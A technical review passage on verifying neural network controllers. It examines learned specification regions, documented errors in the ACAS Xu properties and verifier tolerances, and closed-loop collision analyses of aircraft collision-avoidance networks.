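The 2021 method combined the worst heading in a cell with the worst steering angle, even when no single state produces both. Cai and colleagues made the analysis more precise by putting the equations of motion into the same network as the generator and the controller, and by joining several time steps together. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking problem, where the generator produces images with 24 times as many values, the older method could not prove any state safe.

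Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the region in the space of latent variables. Their networks steer a simulated car from images of 80 by 64 pixels. An encoder compresses each image into eight latent variables, and a decoder turns eight such variables back into an image. They group the images by steering action, encode each group, take the smallest polytope that contains the encoded points, and enlarge it slightly. The verifier then checks, for example, that every point in the "left" polytope decodes to an image for which the controller steers left.

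Both controllers met all five specifications on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. When the researchers added brighter, darker or blurred images and rebuilt the polytopes, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. (They mark a proved specification "SAT", which in the competition's terms would mean a violation.)

What these proofs establish depends on how images are assigned to the "left" group. The formula that defines the groups sorts images by the output of the controller under test, although the action that the simulator's autopilot recorded for each image would be a sensible reference. If the controller steers left at a right bend, that image goes into the "left" group, and the specification requires the wrong action. The proof then establishes that the controller treats similar images alike, which is a weaker result than showing that it steers correctly.

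The polytope also includes every point between two images of left bends. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that these points should have the same steering actions because the decoder is continuous. But continuity only rules out sudden jumps, so a point halfway between two left bends could still decode to a straight road.

### Patterns of active neurons

A region can also come from the network under test, without a second model. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) proposed using patterns of on and off neurons as input regions. In their small example, one neuron is on when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and another is off when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The network assigns every input that satisfies both inequalities to class 1, so this pattern defines an input region where the specification already holds.

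If a pattern fixes a neuron together with all the neurons that feed into it, the region is convex. If it fixes only neurons in a later layer, the region is a union of convex regions. Such a union can contain images that are far apart in pixel values, which makes these patterns attractive for image recognition.

Geng and colleagues learn patterns of neuron activity from data. They pass all the training images of one digit through the network and record which neurons are on for at least 99% of the images and which are off for at least 99%. For the digit 1, they used Marabou to prove that no possible image with this pattern gets another label. They describe the pattern as, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit. It covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, while boxes around the training images covered none. Coverage for the other nine digits ranges from 71% to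 82%.

Changing the 99% threshold greatly changes the size of the region. At 100%, the pattern includes only the neurons on which all the training images agree, so it has fewer constraints and covers more inputs, including 1,124 of the test images. This region is too large, because some inputs match the patterns of two digits at once. At 90%, many more neurons qualify, and the pattern covers only 126 test images.

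Results were more modest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the researchers combined patterns with a radius around each image. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, the verifier proved three of seven images robust, and it checked each image against only one of the nine rival classes.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead author, enlarges the regions by dropping neurons from a pattern as long as the proof still succeeds. One example is a head-on encounter from ACAS Xu. The figures below are shares of the area that belongs to the advisory "weak left".

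| Region | Share of the area covered |
| --- | --- |
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns for the same three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same, with unnecessary neurons dropped | 32.43% |

The gain over boxes is large, but two thirds of the area remains uncovered.

A more basic weakness of patterns as safety specifications is that they describe how the network processes an image, and the proof establishes only that this processing leads to a certain label. If the network processes a 7 as it would a 1, the 7 falls inside the region for 1, and the proof guarantees that the network labels it "1". Geng and colleagues found a test image labelled 7 that matched a verified pattern for 1. They attribute the mismatch to the label, since the image looks ambiguous to people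 too, but the proof does not show whether the label or the network is correct. A pattern is also specific to one network, so retraining the network means finding a new region.

### Boxes drawn by a decision tree

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) learns regions for networks that help run computer systems. It trains a decision tree, which sorts data by simple questions such as whether the third reading is above 0.7. Each answer limits one input, so each path through the tree ends in a box. For classification, the network must output the most common label in the box. If the output is a number, it must lie within one standard deviation of the box's average.

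People had also written specifications by hand for one task, predicting the speed of a mobile connection from its last four values. Their rules continue the trend in those values, so after 0, 2, 4 and 6, for instance, the next value should be 8.

| Task | Inputs | Method | Test data inside some box | Share of that data with an allowed output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection speed | 4 | Written by people | 41% | 90% |
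| Connection speed | 4 | Uniform grid | 99.6% | 78% |
| Connection speed | 4 | AutoSpec | 99.98% | 72% |
| Detecting intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | 99.96% |
| Choosing a radio beam | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 100% | 43% |

The human-written rules cover less than half of the data but are right more often. AutoSpec covers almost everything, but 28% of the real speed measurements violate its specifications. This is roughly the expected rate, because its rule for numbers allows values within one standard deviation of the average, and about a third of a bell-shaped distribution lies outside that range. Even a network that predicted every measurement perfectly would therefore violate the specifications. They are better suited to finding suspicious behaviour than to stating what must never happen. In one counterexample they revealed, the speed had been rising steadily and the network predicted a sharp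 fall.

Jin and colleagues also give each box a statistical certificate of its accuracy. All of AutoSpec's boxes pass the certificate's test, even on the radio task, where most of the data violates them, because the certificate divides a box's errors by the size of the whole dataset. For example, if a box contains 50 of 50,000 data points and is wrong about all 50, its errors are only 0.1% of the dataset. Its measured accuracy is therefore 99.9%, and the certificate guarantees at least 99.35% with 95% confidence.

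Dividing by the number of points in the box would give an accuracy of zero. It would also widen the statistical margin from about 0.5 to 17 percentage points, because the box contains only 50 data points. The formula also assumes that the box was chosen before looking at the data, but AutoSpec uses the same data to draw its boxes and measure their accuracy. Measuring accuracy on fresh data would fix this second problem.

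### Failures that people recognise but cannot write down

The methods described so far learn when a requirement applies. In robotics, what counts as a failure can be just as hard to specify. Anyone watching a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets can see whether it spills them, but a written failure set would need to include the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn a failure set from camera images. They start with a world model, a network that compresses what the robot observes into a latent vector z and predicts the next vector F(z, a) after an action a. A classifier then gives each latent vector a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.

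From there the calculation is the same as for the backward reachable set of a car or an aircraft, with the world model in place of the equations of motion:

> V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(F(z, a)) that any action a can achieve

V(z) is negative if the failure has already happened or if no sequence of actions can prevent it. A latent vector has too many dimensions to calculate V exactly, so the researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. The resulting safety filter lets any controller act, including a person operating a robot arm remotely, and takes over when the next action would bring V too low. On a real arm, the filter kept the contents of a bag from spilling.

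The filter has no proof of safety. The world model may predict wrongly, the classifier may miss a spill, and reinforcement learning only approximates V. The main concern is situations unlike the training data, where the filter can make confident errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore estimates the uncertainty of the world model's predictions. It uses held-out data to set a limit on this uncertainty, and the filter steers the robot away from states beyond the limit as if they were failures. This makes the robot more cautious, but it only helps with hazards for which the estimated uncertainty exceeds the limit.

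### Constraints inferred from safe behaviour

Examples of failure can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so inverse constraint learning uses safe demonstrations instead. It identifies states that the demonstrators avoid even though entering them would help reach the goal, and infers that these states are forbidden.

In *Your Learned Constraint Is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that this procedure recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which includes the failure set but is larger.

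A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Careful drivers of this car never travel at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, so the learned constraint forbids that state, even though the car has not hit anything. This is convenient when the constraint is used for the same car, because the region already contains the result of the backward calculation.

The region becomes inaccurate when braking performance changes. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres to stop, so the constraint forbids safe states. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres, but the constraint allows a gap of 45 metres, from which a crash is unavoidable. A true failure set, such as "touching the obstacle", would apply in both cases, and engineers could redo the backward calculation with the new braking figure.

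### What a proof against a learned region guarantees

Let R be the set of inputs that people have in mind, such as all images of a right bend, and let L be the learned region. The verifier proves that f(x) is never unsafe for any x in L. An input can then be in R and produce an unsafe output only if it lies outside L:

> P(x is in R and f(x) is unsafe) ≤ P(x is in R but not in L)

The proof establishes how the network behaves inside L. The probability on the right depends on which inputs occur in the real world, so it can only be estimated from data. For the Audi network, an image counts towards this probability if the classifier misses the bend or the neuron values fall outside the polytope.

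Engineers can estimate the classifier's share by testing it on fresh labelled images. If it recognises every one of 3,000 right bends, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 0.1%. This holds only if future images come from the same source as the test images, so a test on a single stretch of motorway doesn't bound the miss rate on mountain roads.

The inequality as it stands is useless for generated images. The runway generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Almost every real image lies at least slightly off that surface, which makes the probability on the right-hand side close to the probability of R itself.

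A proof about generated images can still support conclusions about real ones if small differences between images have small effects on the controller's output. Suppose every real image lies within a distance r of a generated image for the same position and heading, and the controller's output changes by at most k for each unit of distance. The output for the real image is then within k·r of one that the proof covers, so an engineer can prove the requirement with a margin of k·r. Katz and colleagues measured such distances on their training images but did not add the margin to their proof. They suggest, as future work, combining generated variation with pixel noise, which would have a similar effect.

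Parameshwaran and Wang directly measure the effect of image reconstruction on the controller. They assume that the controller's outputs for a reconstructed image and its original differ by at most ε, and aim for an ε of about 1% of the output. Their specification for left turns requires a steering value of at most 0. To cover the original images as well, it would have to require a value of at most −ε.

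Both r and ε come from samples, and a camera in use will eventually take a worse picture than any in the samples. A monitor can catch some of these cases while the system runs. The one for the Audi network warns the driver or another system that the proof no longer applies when the neuron values leave the polytope. It gives no warning when the classifier misses a bend but the neuron values stay inside the polytope. Detecting that error requires a separate source of information, such as a map that shows a bend where the classifier reports a straight road.

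## Documented errors in written specifications

Engineers can estimate how much a learned region misses by testing it on fresh examples. A hand-written region has no test set, so finding a mistake means comparing its numbers with what its author intended. The ACAS Xu properties allow several such comparisons because their definitions are public and researchers have run verifiers on them since 2017.

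### A requirement whose authors accepted the violations

Property 2 has the same input region as property 1, with a slow intruder at least 17 km away. It requires that clear of conflict (COC) never have the highest score. The lowest score marks the best advisory, so COC must never be the worst of the five. This is a weak requirement, because most people would expect COC to be the best advisory at that distance.

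Katz and colleagues checked the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn and found counterexamples on 35 of them. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable.

This explains only part of the result, because a bias towards repeating "weak left" can make weak left score better than COC, but in a violation the other three turns also score better than COC. The consequences still look mild. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,260 feet per second at most, so they are at least 44 seconds apart, and an unnecessary turn at that distance is more of a nuisance than a danger. Property 1 also holds on all 45 networks, so whenever COC has the highest score, all five scores are at most 1,500, the limit property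 1 sets for COC.

The networks' violations led the researchers to notice that they did not need this requirement. If all 36 networks had satisfied it, the paper would have reported 36 proofs, and probably nobody would have asked whether the designers wanted the property. Looking up the counterexamples in the original table would have shown whether the table also ranks COC last for those inputs. Katz and colleagues report such a comparison for property 8 but not for property 2.

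Later papers kept using the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) measures the violation rate, the share of the region where the property fails, instead of looking for a single violation. Its exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. The violation rate is the combined share of the pieces in which every input is a violation. This takes too long on large problems, so the paper also presents a way to compute a lower bound that is correct with high probability. On the network for a previous weak left advisory and 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, property 2 fails on at least 2.35% of its region.

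Marzari and colleagues call these inputs unsafe. They suggest using violation rates to choose the safest of several networks, guide training and estimate the probability of an error. They also suggest using the violating inputs to block unsafe actions. For property 2, all of these uses would penalise a network for behaviour that the people who wrote the property accept. The 2.35% also gives every point in the region equal weight, so it is not the probability of a violation in flight.

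### Three counts of the same violations

Marzari and colleagues report that 34 networks violate property 2, one fewer than in 2017. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives results by network and finds that the property holds for the one used when the previous advisory was weak right and 5 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation. That is consistent with the single proof from 2017, but a count of 34 would require a second network to satisfy the property. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic, which they acknowledge does not guarantee correct results, so one of their 35 counterexamples may be false. Running the network on that counterexample would show whether it is.

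The verification competition checks property 2 on all 45 networks, so its results are relevant to the 2017 explanation. According to Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 violations. Properties 3 and 4 can account for at most three violations each, and properties 7 and 8 for at most one each. Verifiers have proved the other five properties wherever the competition checks them, so at least 39 of the 47 violations must be of property 2.

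At most 35 of those can come from the 36 networks checked in 2017, so at least four must come from the nine networks for which the previous advisory was COC. A bias towards repeating the previous advisory cannot explain why COC ranks last on these networks, because it would favour COC. The networks may be wrong, or the original table may contain the same odd ranking. Either way, the reason Katz and colleagues gave for accepting the violations does not apply here.

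### Properties applied to the wrong networks

The competition applies properties 3 and 4, which forbid COC when an intruder is directly ahead, to all 45 networks, including three that Katz and colleagues excluded. Those three cover cases where the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition follows later work by Katz and colleagues, so the exclusion was lost even though people who knew the properties well were involved.

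*NNV* (2020), a paper about a verifier of the same name, lists the results of property 3 for every network. Exactly three networks violate it, and they are the three that Katz and colleagues left out. Reluplex, Marabou, ReluVal and NNV's exact method all agree. A few rows show the pattern:

| Previous advisory | Seconds until loss of vertical separation | Property 3 | In the 2017 scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
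| COC | 40 | Proved | Yes |
| COC | 60 | Violated | No |
| COC | 80 | Violated | No |
| COC | 100 | Violated | No |
| Weak left | 60 | Proved | Yes |
| Strong right | 100 | Proved | Yes |

The 42 proofs from 2017 show that only the same three networks can violate property 4. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that such violations exist. Its method divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear and searches them one at a time. For properties 3 and 4, it found every violating network after searching a single piece, whereas for property 2 it needed about 10,000 pieces to identify most of them. COC is therefore probably the usual output of the networks that violate properties 3 and 4 in the input regions those properties cover.

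The three networks' answer is also sensible, because the encounters in property 3's region are over within a second and those in property 4's region within nine, long before vertical separation is lost. An engineer who read "violated" as a fault in the networks might retrain them until they passed, which would train them to advise unnecessary turns, one of the faults the properties were supposed to detect. Property 7 forbids strong turns on the 100-second network, so if that network also satisfied property 3 or 4, it would have to advise a weak turn in these encounters.

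The original scope of Property 3 is also questionable. Katz and colleagues included the 12 networks where the previous advisory is a turn and at least 60 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation, even though vertical separation lasts just as long there as on the networks they excluded. The property holds on those 12, perhaps because the networks tend to repeat a turn. Whoever chose the 42 networks may have based the choice on what the networks or the table already did, rather than on when an aircraft needs to turn.

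This kind of mistake is easy to make because the previous advisory and the vertical time only determine which network to run. A file for one network therefore has no variable for "less than 60 seconds left", so the condition appears only in a separate list that pairs files with networks. A specification for the whole system, with all seven inputs, would keep the condition next to the requirement. Reviewing the counterexamples would do the same if each one included its vertical time.

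### Headings near π

Property 3 covers headings from 3.10 to π but not the matching range from −π to −3.10, although π and −π are the same direction.

Consider two encounters in which the aircraft are 1,650 feet apart and both fly at 1,000 feet per second:

- The intruder is 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) to the right of the nose, on a heading of 3.1016.
- The intruder is 0.02 radians to the left of the nose, on a heading of −3.1016.

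The encounters with an intruder on the left and an intruder on the right are mirror images, and both end in a collision if neither aircraft turns. The property covers only the intruder on the right.

The proof for one side does not carry over to the other, because training does not force a network to treat left and right alike. Swapping left and right also swaps the previous advisory, so mirroring a result about the weak-left network gives a claim about the weak-right network.

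Katz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in property 6, which covers intruders on either side of the aircraft by joining two ranges of direction with an "or". Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 restrict the heading to a narrow range next to −π. This makes sense for property 5, since an intruder on the left with such a heading is moving towards the aircraft's path. Property 3 otherwise treats left and right equally, and Katz and colleagues give no reason for including only one side, so the omission is probably an oversight.

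No verifier could have reported the omission, because all 42 proofs are correct for the region as written. Someone reading the limits would notice it only by keeping the angle convention in mind. Listing a few encounters that the property should cover, along with their mirror images, and checking whether each was inside the region would also have exposed it. Correcting the omission takes one more query per network.

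Property 6 has a smaller error. It covers distances up to 62,000 feet, but the networks' input range ends at 60,760 feet. The proof is still valid because it covers slightly more than it needs to, but a counterexample at 61,500 feet would have involved an input that the network never receives.

### Feet, radians and scaled inputs

The limits in the ACAS Xu properties must be converted from feet, radians and feet per second to the networks' scaled coordinates before a verifier can use them. This conversion is a simple case of the embedding gap. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that the VNN-LIB format does not record which conversion the specification's author used.

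Forgetting to convert a limit to the network's scale can make a proof meaningless. Property 1 requires a COC score of at most 1,500. The original score is the network's scaled output multiplied by about 374, plus 7.5. If an engineer converts the inputs but leaves the limit at 1,500, the property allows scores of up to about 561,000 on the original scale, and almost any network would pass. The other nine properties only compare scores with each other, so this mistake does not affect them.

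If someone forgets to convert the inputs, the file requires a scaled distance of at least 55,947.691, but scaled distances end at about 0.68. If the file also lists the normal range of each input, no input satisfies both conditions. The input region is then empty, so the verifier proves any property it is given.

Alberti and colleagues want engineers to write the property in its original units and have software do the conversion. Their platform, CAISAR, reads a specification that includes the scaling formulas and adds those formulas to the network as extra operations, so the verifier receives limits in feet and radians. To test this, they ran all ten properties in both forms, each on one network, and compared the answers.

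Each property means the same thing in scaled form and in the original units, so a verifier should give the same answer for both. The verifier nnenum did, except on three properties where it crashed because of a known bug. But maraboupy, a Python version of the verifier Marabou, proved properties 4, 5 and 9 in scaled form and reported counterexamples to all three in the original units. Alberti and colleagues attribute the contradiction to maraboupy, which also reported a counterexample to the scaled form of property 10, although Marabou itself proved it. They suspect that rounding caused the discrepancy on property 10, and they reported the inconsistency to the developers.

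The written regions were therefore not at fault, but an engineer using only maraboupy could have concluded otherwise and "corrected" three sound properties. Running the network on each reported counterexample takes little compute and can prevent this mistake. If the input lies outside the region or the output is safe, the fault is in the tool or the conversion.

### Copying errors and an empty unsafe region

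Long numbers with no obvious meaning are easy to copy incorrectly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the distance limit in property 2 as 55,947.961 feet instead of 55,947.691. The swapped digits move the boundary by only 0.27 feet (about 8 centimetres), so the error has no practical effect. A reader is unlikely to spot it, but a mistake in the equivalent scaled limit of 0.6 would be easy to notice.

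The same paper's formula for violating property 2 contains a more serious error. As printed, a violation occurs when the highest of all five scores minus the COC score is less than zero. COC is one of the five, so this difference can never be negative. The unsafe region is therefore empty, and every network satisfies the property. The formula should use the highest of the other four scores.

This may be only a printing error, since the code behind the paper's results could use the correct formula. But if the same mistake got into a verifier's input file, the verifier would quickly produce a proof for every network. An engineer can catch the mistake without running a network by using a solver to check whether any list of five scores satisfies the output condition; if none does, the condition is wrong.

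### Yes-or-no inputs

Some inputs have only two possible values, such as whether an aircraft's landing gear is down. Verifiers usually work with continuous ranges, so engineers write such an input as a number between 0 and 1. The region then also contains 0.5, which corresponds to nothing in the real world. A proof over the whole range is still valid for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.5 is meaningless, and excluding it requires an additional constraint.

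Katz and colleagues needed such a constraint in their proof that verification is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three yes-or-no statements, of which at least one must be true, and the question is whether some set of answers satisfies every clause. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, they choose a very small number ε, have the network compute

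> max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 meet this requirement. But x = 0.5 gives a result of 0, which the requirement allows. In fact, every x from 0 to 1 passes.

If every input is 0.5, the three statements in each clause add up to 1.5. The network counts a clause as satisfied when the sum is at least 1, so it accepts this input as a solution to every puzzle, including those that have none. The theorem still holds, because requiring the result to lie between ε/2 and ε excludes the middle values and the rest of the argument works.

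Trying the construction on a puzzle with no solution would have exposed the mistake. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark includes 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Its networks have a second output that is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1, and the specification requires this output to be at most zero. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of verifiers, but problems with known answers test the translation into numbers equally well.

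### Tolerances that changed the question

Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the software that runs the network can disagree slightly about an output. Before 2026, the competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because a property that holds for the original limits can fail for the relaxed ones.

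For example, a network might return its input unchanged, with inputs from 0 to 1 and an unsafe region of all outputs of at least 1.00005. This network is safe because its output never exceeds 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input 1 counts as a counterexample. One verifier could prove the property while another reported a violation, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

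A tolerance on inputs can matter even more. The input region of property 4 has no volume, so any tolerance gives it some thickness, and a verifier can then report a counterexample at a heading that the property does not cover.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output also lies exactly within the unsafe region, the property counts as violated. If the output misses the region by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another verifier's proof as wrong.

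Two contradictory answers can therefore both still earn full points, but a near miss no longer proves a violation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference software also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might pass on one implementation and fail on another. Engineers who need a safety margin can avoid much of this difficulty by slightly enlarging the unsafe region. The margin is then part of the specification, where reviewers can question its size.

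### Specification languages and simpler checks

Researchers have designed specification languages to prevent some of these errors. CAISAR uses WhyML, a language from conventional program verification, and Alberti and colleagues name Vehicle as another promising language. Both let people write a property at a higher level and generate the verifier's query from it.

WhyML is strongly typed, so the software rejects operations on the wrong kind of data. Specification writers can also define a condition such as "the intruder is distant and slow" once and reuse it by name. A regulator can read such a definition much more easily than a list of scaled limits. The scaling constants appear in one place, but someone still has to enter them correctly.

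Types would not have caught most of the errors described above. CAISAR's built-in types include whole numbers, decimals, vectors and models, but not angles that wrap around at π. The range from 3.10 to π and the requirement that COC never come last are both well-typed. A language that allows conditions on the vertical time can express the correct scope of property 3, but the person writing the specification can still leave those conditions out.

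The conversion can also slow verification. PyRAT, another verifier in the test by Alberti and colleagues, settled six of the ten properties in scaled form but only two in the original units, and it timed out on the rest. CAISAR represents each calculation on the inputs as many small operations, while verifiers work best on large blocks of numbers. Alberti and colleagues also note that few verifiers support the if-then-else operator, so CAISAR uses only simple arithmetic. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a specification that people can check easily and one that a verifier can settle in time.

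Empty regions are much easier to detect, using the two queries that Marzari and colleagues use for counting. If a region contains neither a violating input nor a satisfying one, it is empty. They state that a verifier can never return "none" for both queries, which is true only for non-empty regions. Running both queries before trusting a proof would catch unconverted input limits and a lower limit above the upper one. It would not catch the unconverted score limit in property 1, because that region contains inputs that satisfy the property. An engineer could check for that error by testing the specification on a deliberately bad network, such as one that gives COC a score of 5,000 everywhere, and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

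A reference system can reveal more than any of these checks because it provides an independent answer. The ACAS Xu table could show whether a violation of property 2 reflects the intended design, but not whether the design is right. Most networks have no such table, so people have to judge each counterexample themselves. They also need to look at examples from inside the regions that a verifier has proved, since a successful proof produces no counterexample to prompt a review.

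Nobody knows how common these mistakes are. None of the papers discussed here estimates an error rate for written specifications, and one cannot be estimated from the ACAS Xu properties, because there are only ten of them and researchers have examined them far more closely than most specifications.

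## Whether proved properties make the whole system safe

Even if engineers corrected every error of this kind and a verifier proved all ten ACAS Xu properties as intended, each proof would cover only a single run of one network, because the properties are open-loop. "Do not collide" is a closed-loop property because it depends on dozens of advisories in a row and on how both aircraft move between them.

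### Three steps from the network to the aircraft

Cordeiro and colleagues split the argument for a safe system into three claims:

1. The network has a certain property, stated in terms of its input and output vectors.
2. Any network with that property makes decisions that have a corresponding property in real-world terms, such as feet and turn rates.
3. Any decision-maker with that real-world property keeps the whole system safe.

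A verifier proves only the first claim. The other two have to hold for every network with the property. This is demanding, but it means that engineers who retrain the network only have to prove the first claim again.

For ACAS Xu, the second claim concerns the conversion of feet and radians into scaled inputs, and of five scores into an advisory. The third claim is false for these ten properties. A system could satisfy all ten by advising "clear of conflict" (COC) everywhere except in and just around the small regions where a property requires a turn. In a fast head-on encounter at equal altitude, that system would advise no turn until the last second.

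Julian and Kochenderfer, who helped write the properties, describe them as "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Adler and Jeannin call them "fairly weak" in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The real networks could still be much safer than the ten properties require. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks never lead to a near mid-air collision, under assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The aircraft also turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as an advisory arrives, and flies straight on when the advisory is COC.

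To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the networks. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a table, so they could check it by running it, without a verifier. They then worked backwards from the collision cylinder:

1. Divide all collisions into 4 positions, 11 speeds of the aircraft, 12 speeds of the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of flight (level or changing altitude). This gives 1,267,200 partitions.
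2. For each partition, calculate every state from which the aircraft would have arrived there one second later under the given advisory.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states and keep the ones where a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which clears the partition, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

Unlike a backward reachable set of unavoidable failures, the result contains states from which a better controller might have escaped.

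Rounding changes the system, so Bak and Tran used the original networks to replay the paths they found. If the original networks avoided the collision, Bak and Tran refined the rounding. With the full range of speeds, the search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. The table shows the four counterexamples they published, with speeds in feet per second and distances in feet. Its last column is calculated from the starting positions and speeds they give.

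| Encounter | Aircraft's speed | Intruder's speed | Final distance with the advice | Distance if the aircraft flies straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level, intruder ahead and to the left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 |
| Level, intruder behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,260 |
| Changing altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | about 56,000 when vertical separation runs out |
| Level, slower intruder | 111 | 390 | under 500 | about 75 |

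In the first encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and the turn brought the two aircraft closer together than flying straight would have. The second encounter is the most worrying. The intruder would otherwise have passed more than 4,000 feet away, but the system advised right turns for nearly a minute and steered the aircraft into the intruder's path.

In the fourth encounter, the aircraft flew at ordinary speeds, about 122 and 428 km/h, and were on a collision course from the start. Late in the encounter, the advice changed from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π, the opposite end of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision. If so, the fault lies in how the system represents angles, which falls under the second of the three claims.

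The third encounter is weaker evidence. The paper lists a network for 50 seconds until loss of vertical separation, where other descriptions of ACAS Xu list 40, and in its record of the encounter, networks are switched based on the 50-second value. The final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so the near collision might not occur under the intended switching. The three level encounters don't have this problem, because the time until loss of vertical separation stays at zero.

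These results are for early prototype networks, not a system in service. Even so, property 3 holds for all five networks used in level flight.

### How random simulation compares

Bak and Tran also simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each kind of flight, under the same assumptions. The batches averaged 17.07 near collisions in level flight and 0.07 with changing altitude. At the lower rate, about 14 out of 15 batches would contain none, so a team that ran only one batch would probably have missed the problem.

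The simulations also missed near collisions at less extreme speeds. In level flight, their near collisions involved a slow aircraft, averaging 133 feet per second, and an intruder averaging 998. (The paper's sentence swaps slow and fast, but its figures are clear.) The slowest intruder in any of them flew at 928 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near collision with an intruder at 390.

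Defenders of simulation can reply that aviation does not require zero collisions, only that the system reduce near collisions in encounters that resemble real traffic. Bak and Tran accept that no system could guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. Even without hostile intent, turning intruders are harder to avoid. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters for each type of intruder and found about 8 near collisions per million when the intruder flew straight and 411 to 599 per million when it held a constant turn.

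Comparing the total collisions a system prevents and causes is the right way to decide whether it is worth having. But this comparison can hide a serious fault, because a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one still looks good. Engineers can repair the fault behind that one collision only if somebody finds it, and the backward search was much better than chance at finding such faults.

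### Proofs that cover part of the problem

Many of the near collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the aircraft's own speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the altitude-changing encounter in the table.

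The proof applies to the version of the system with rounded inputs, and the original networks might behave differently between the rounded values. An engineer could install the rounded version instead, though its advice would be slightly worse. The more serious limits are that the proof covers only speeds of roughly 1,100 to 1,320 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and that it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot cylinder between checks. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

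Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues kept the original networks and restricted the encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, they proved ten closed-loop scenarios safe for the five networks used at equal altitude. Each scenario allows some uncertainty about the starting position, for example 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other, and the system updates its advice every two seconds instead of every second. The same five networks produced the level-flight collisions in the table. The results are compatible because, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out, the ten scenarios cover only a small part of the possible encounters. The input regions of closed-loop proofs therefore need as much scrutiny as those of open-loop proofs.

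Julian and Kochenderfer covered every encounter, but for simpler systems. They divided the state space into cells and had a verifier list every advisory a network could give in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. This set includes every state the aircraft can actually reach, plus some it can't, so if the set never touches the cylinder, the system is safe.

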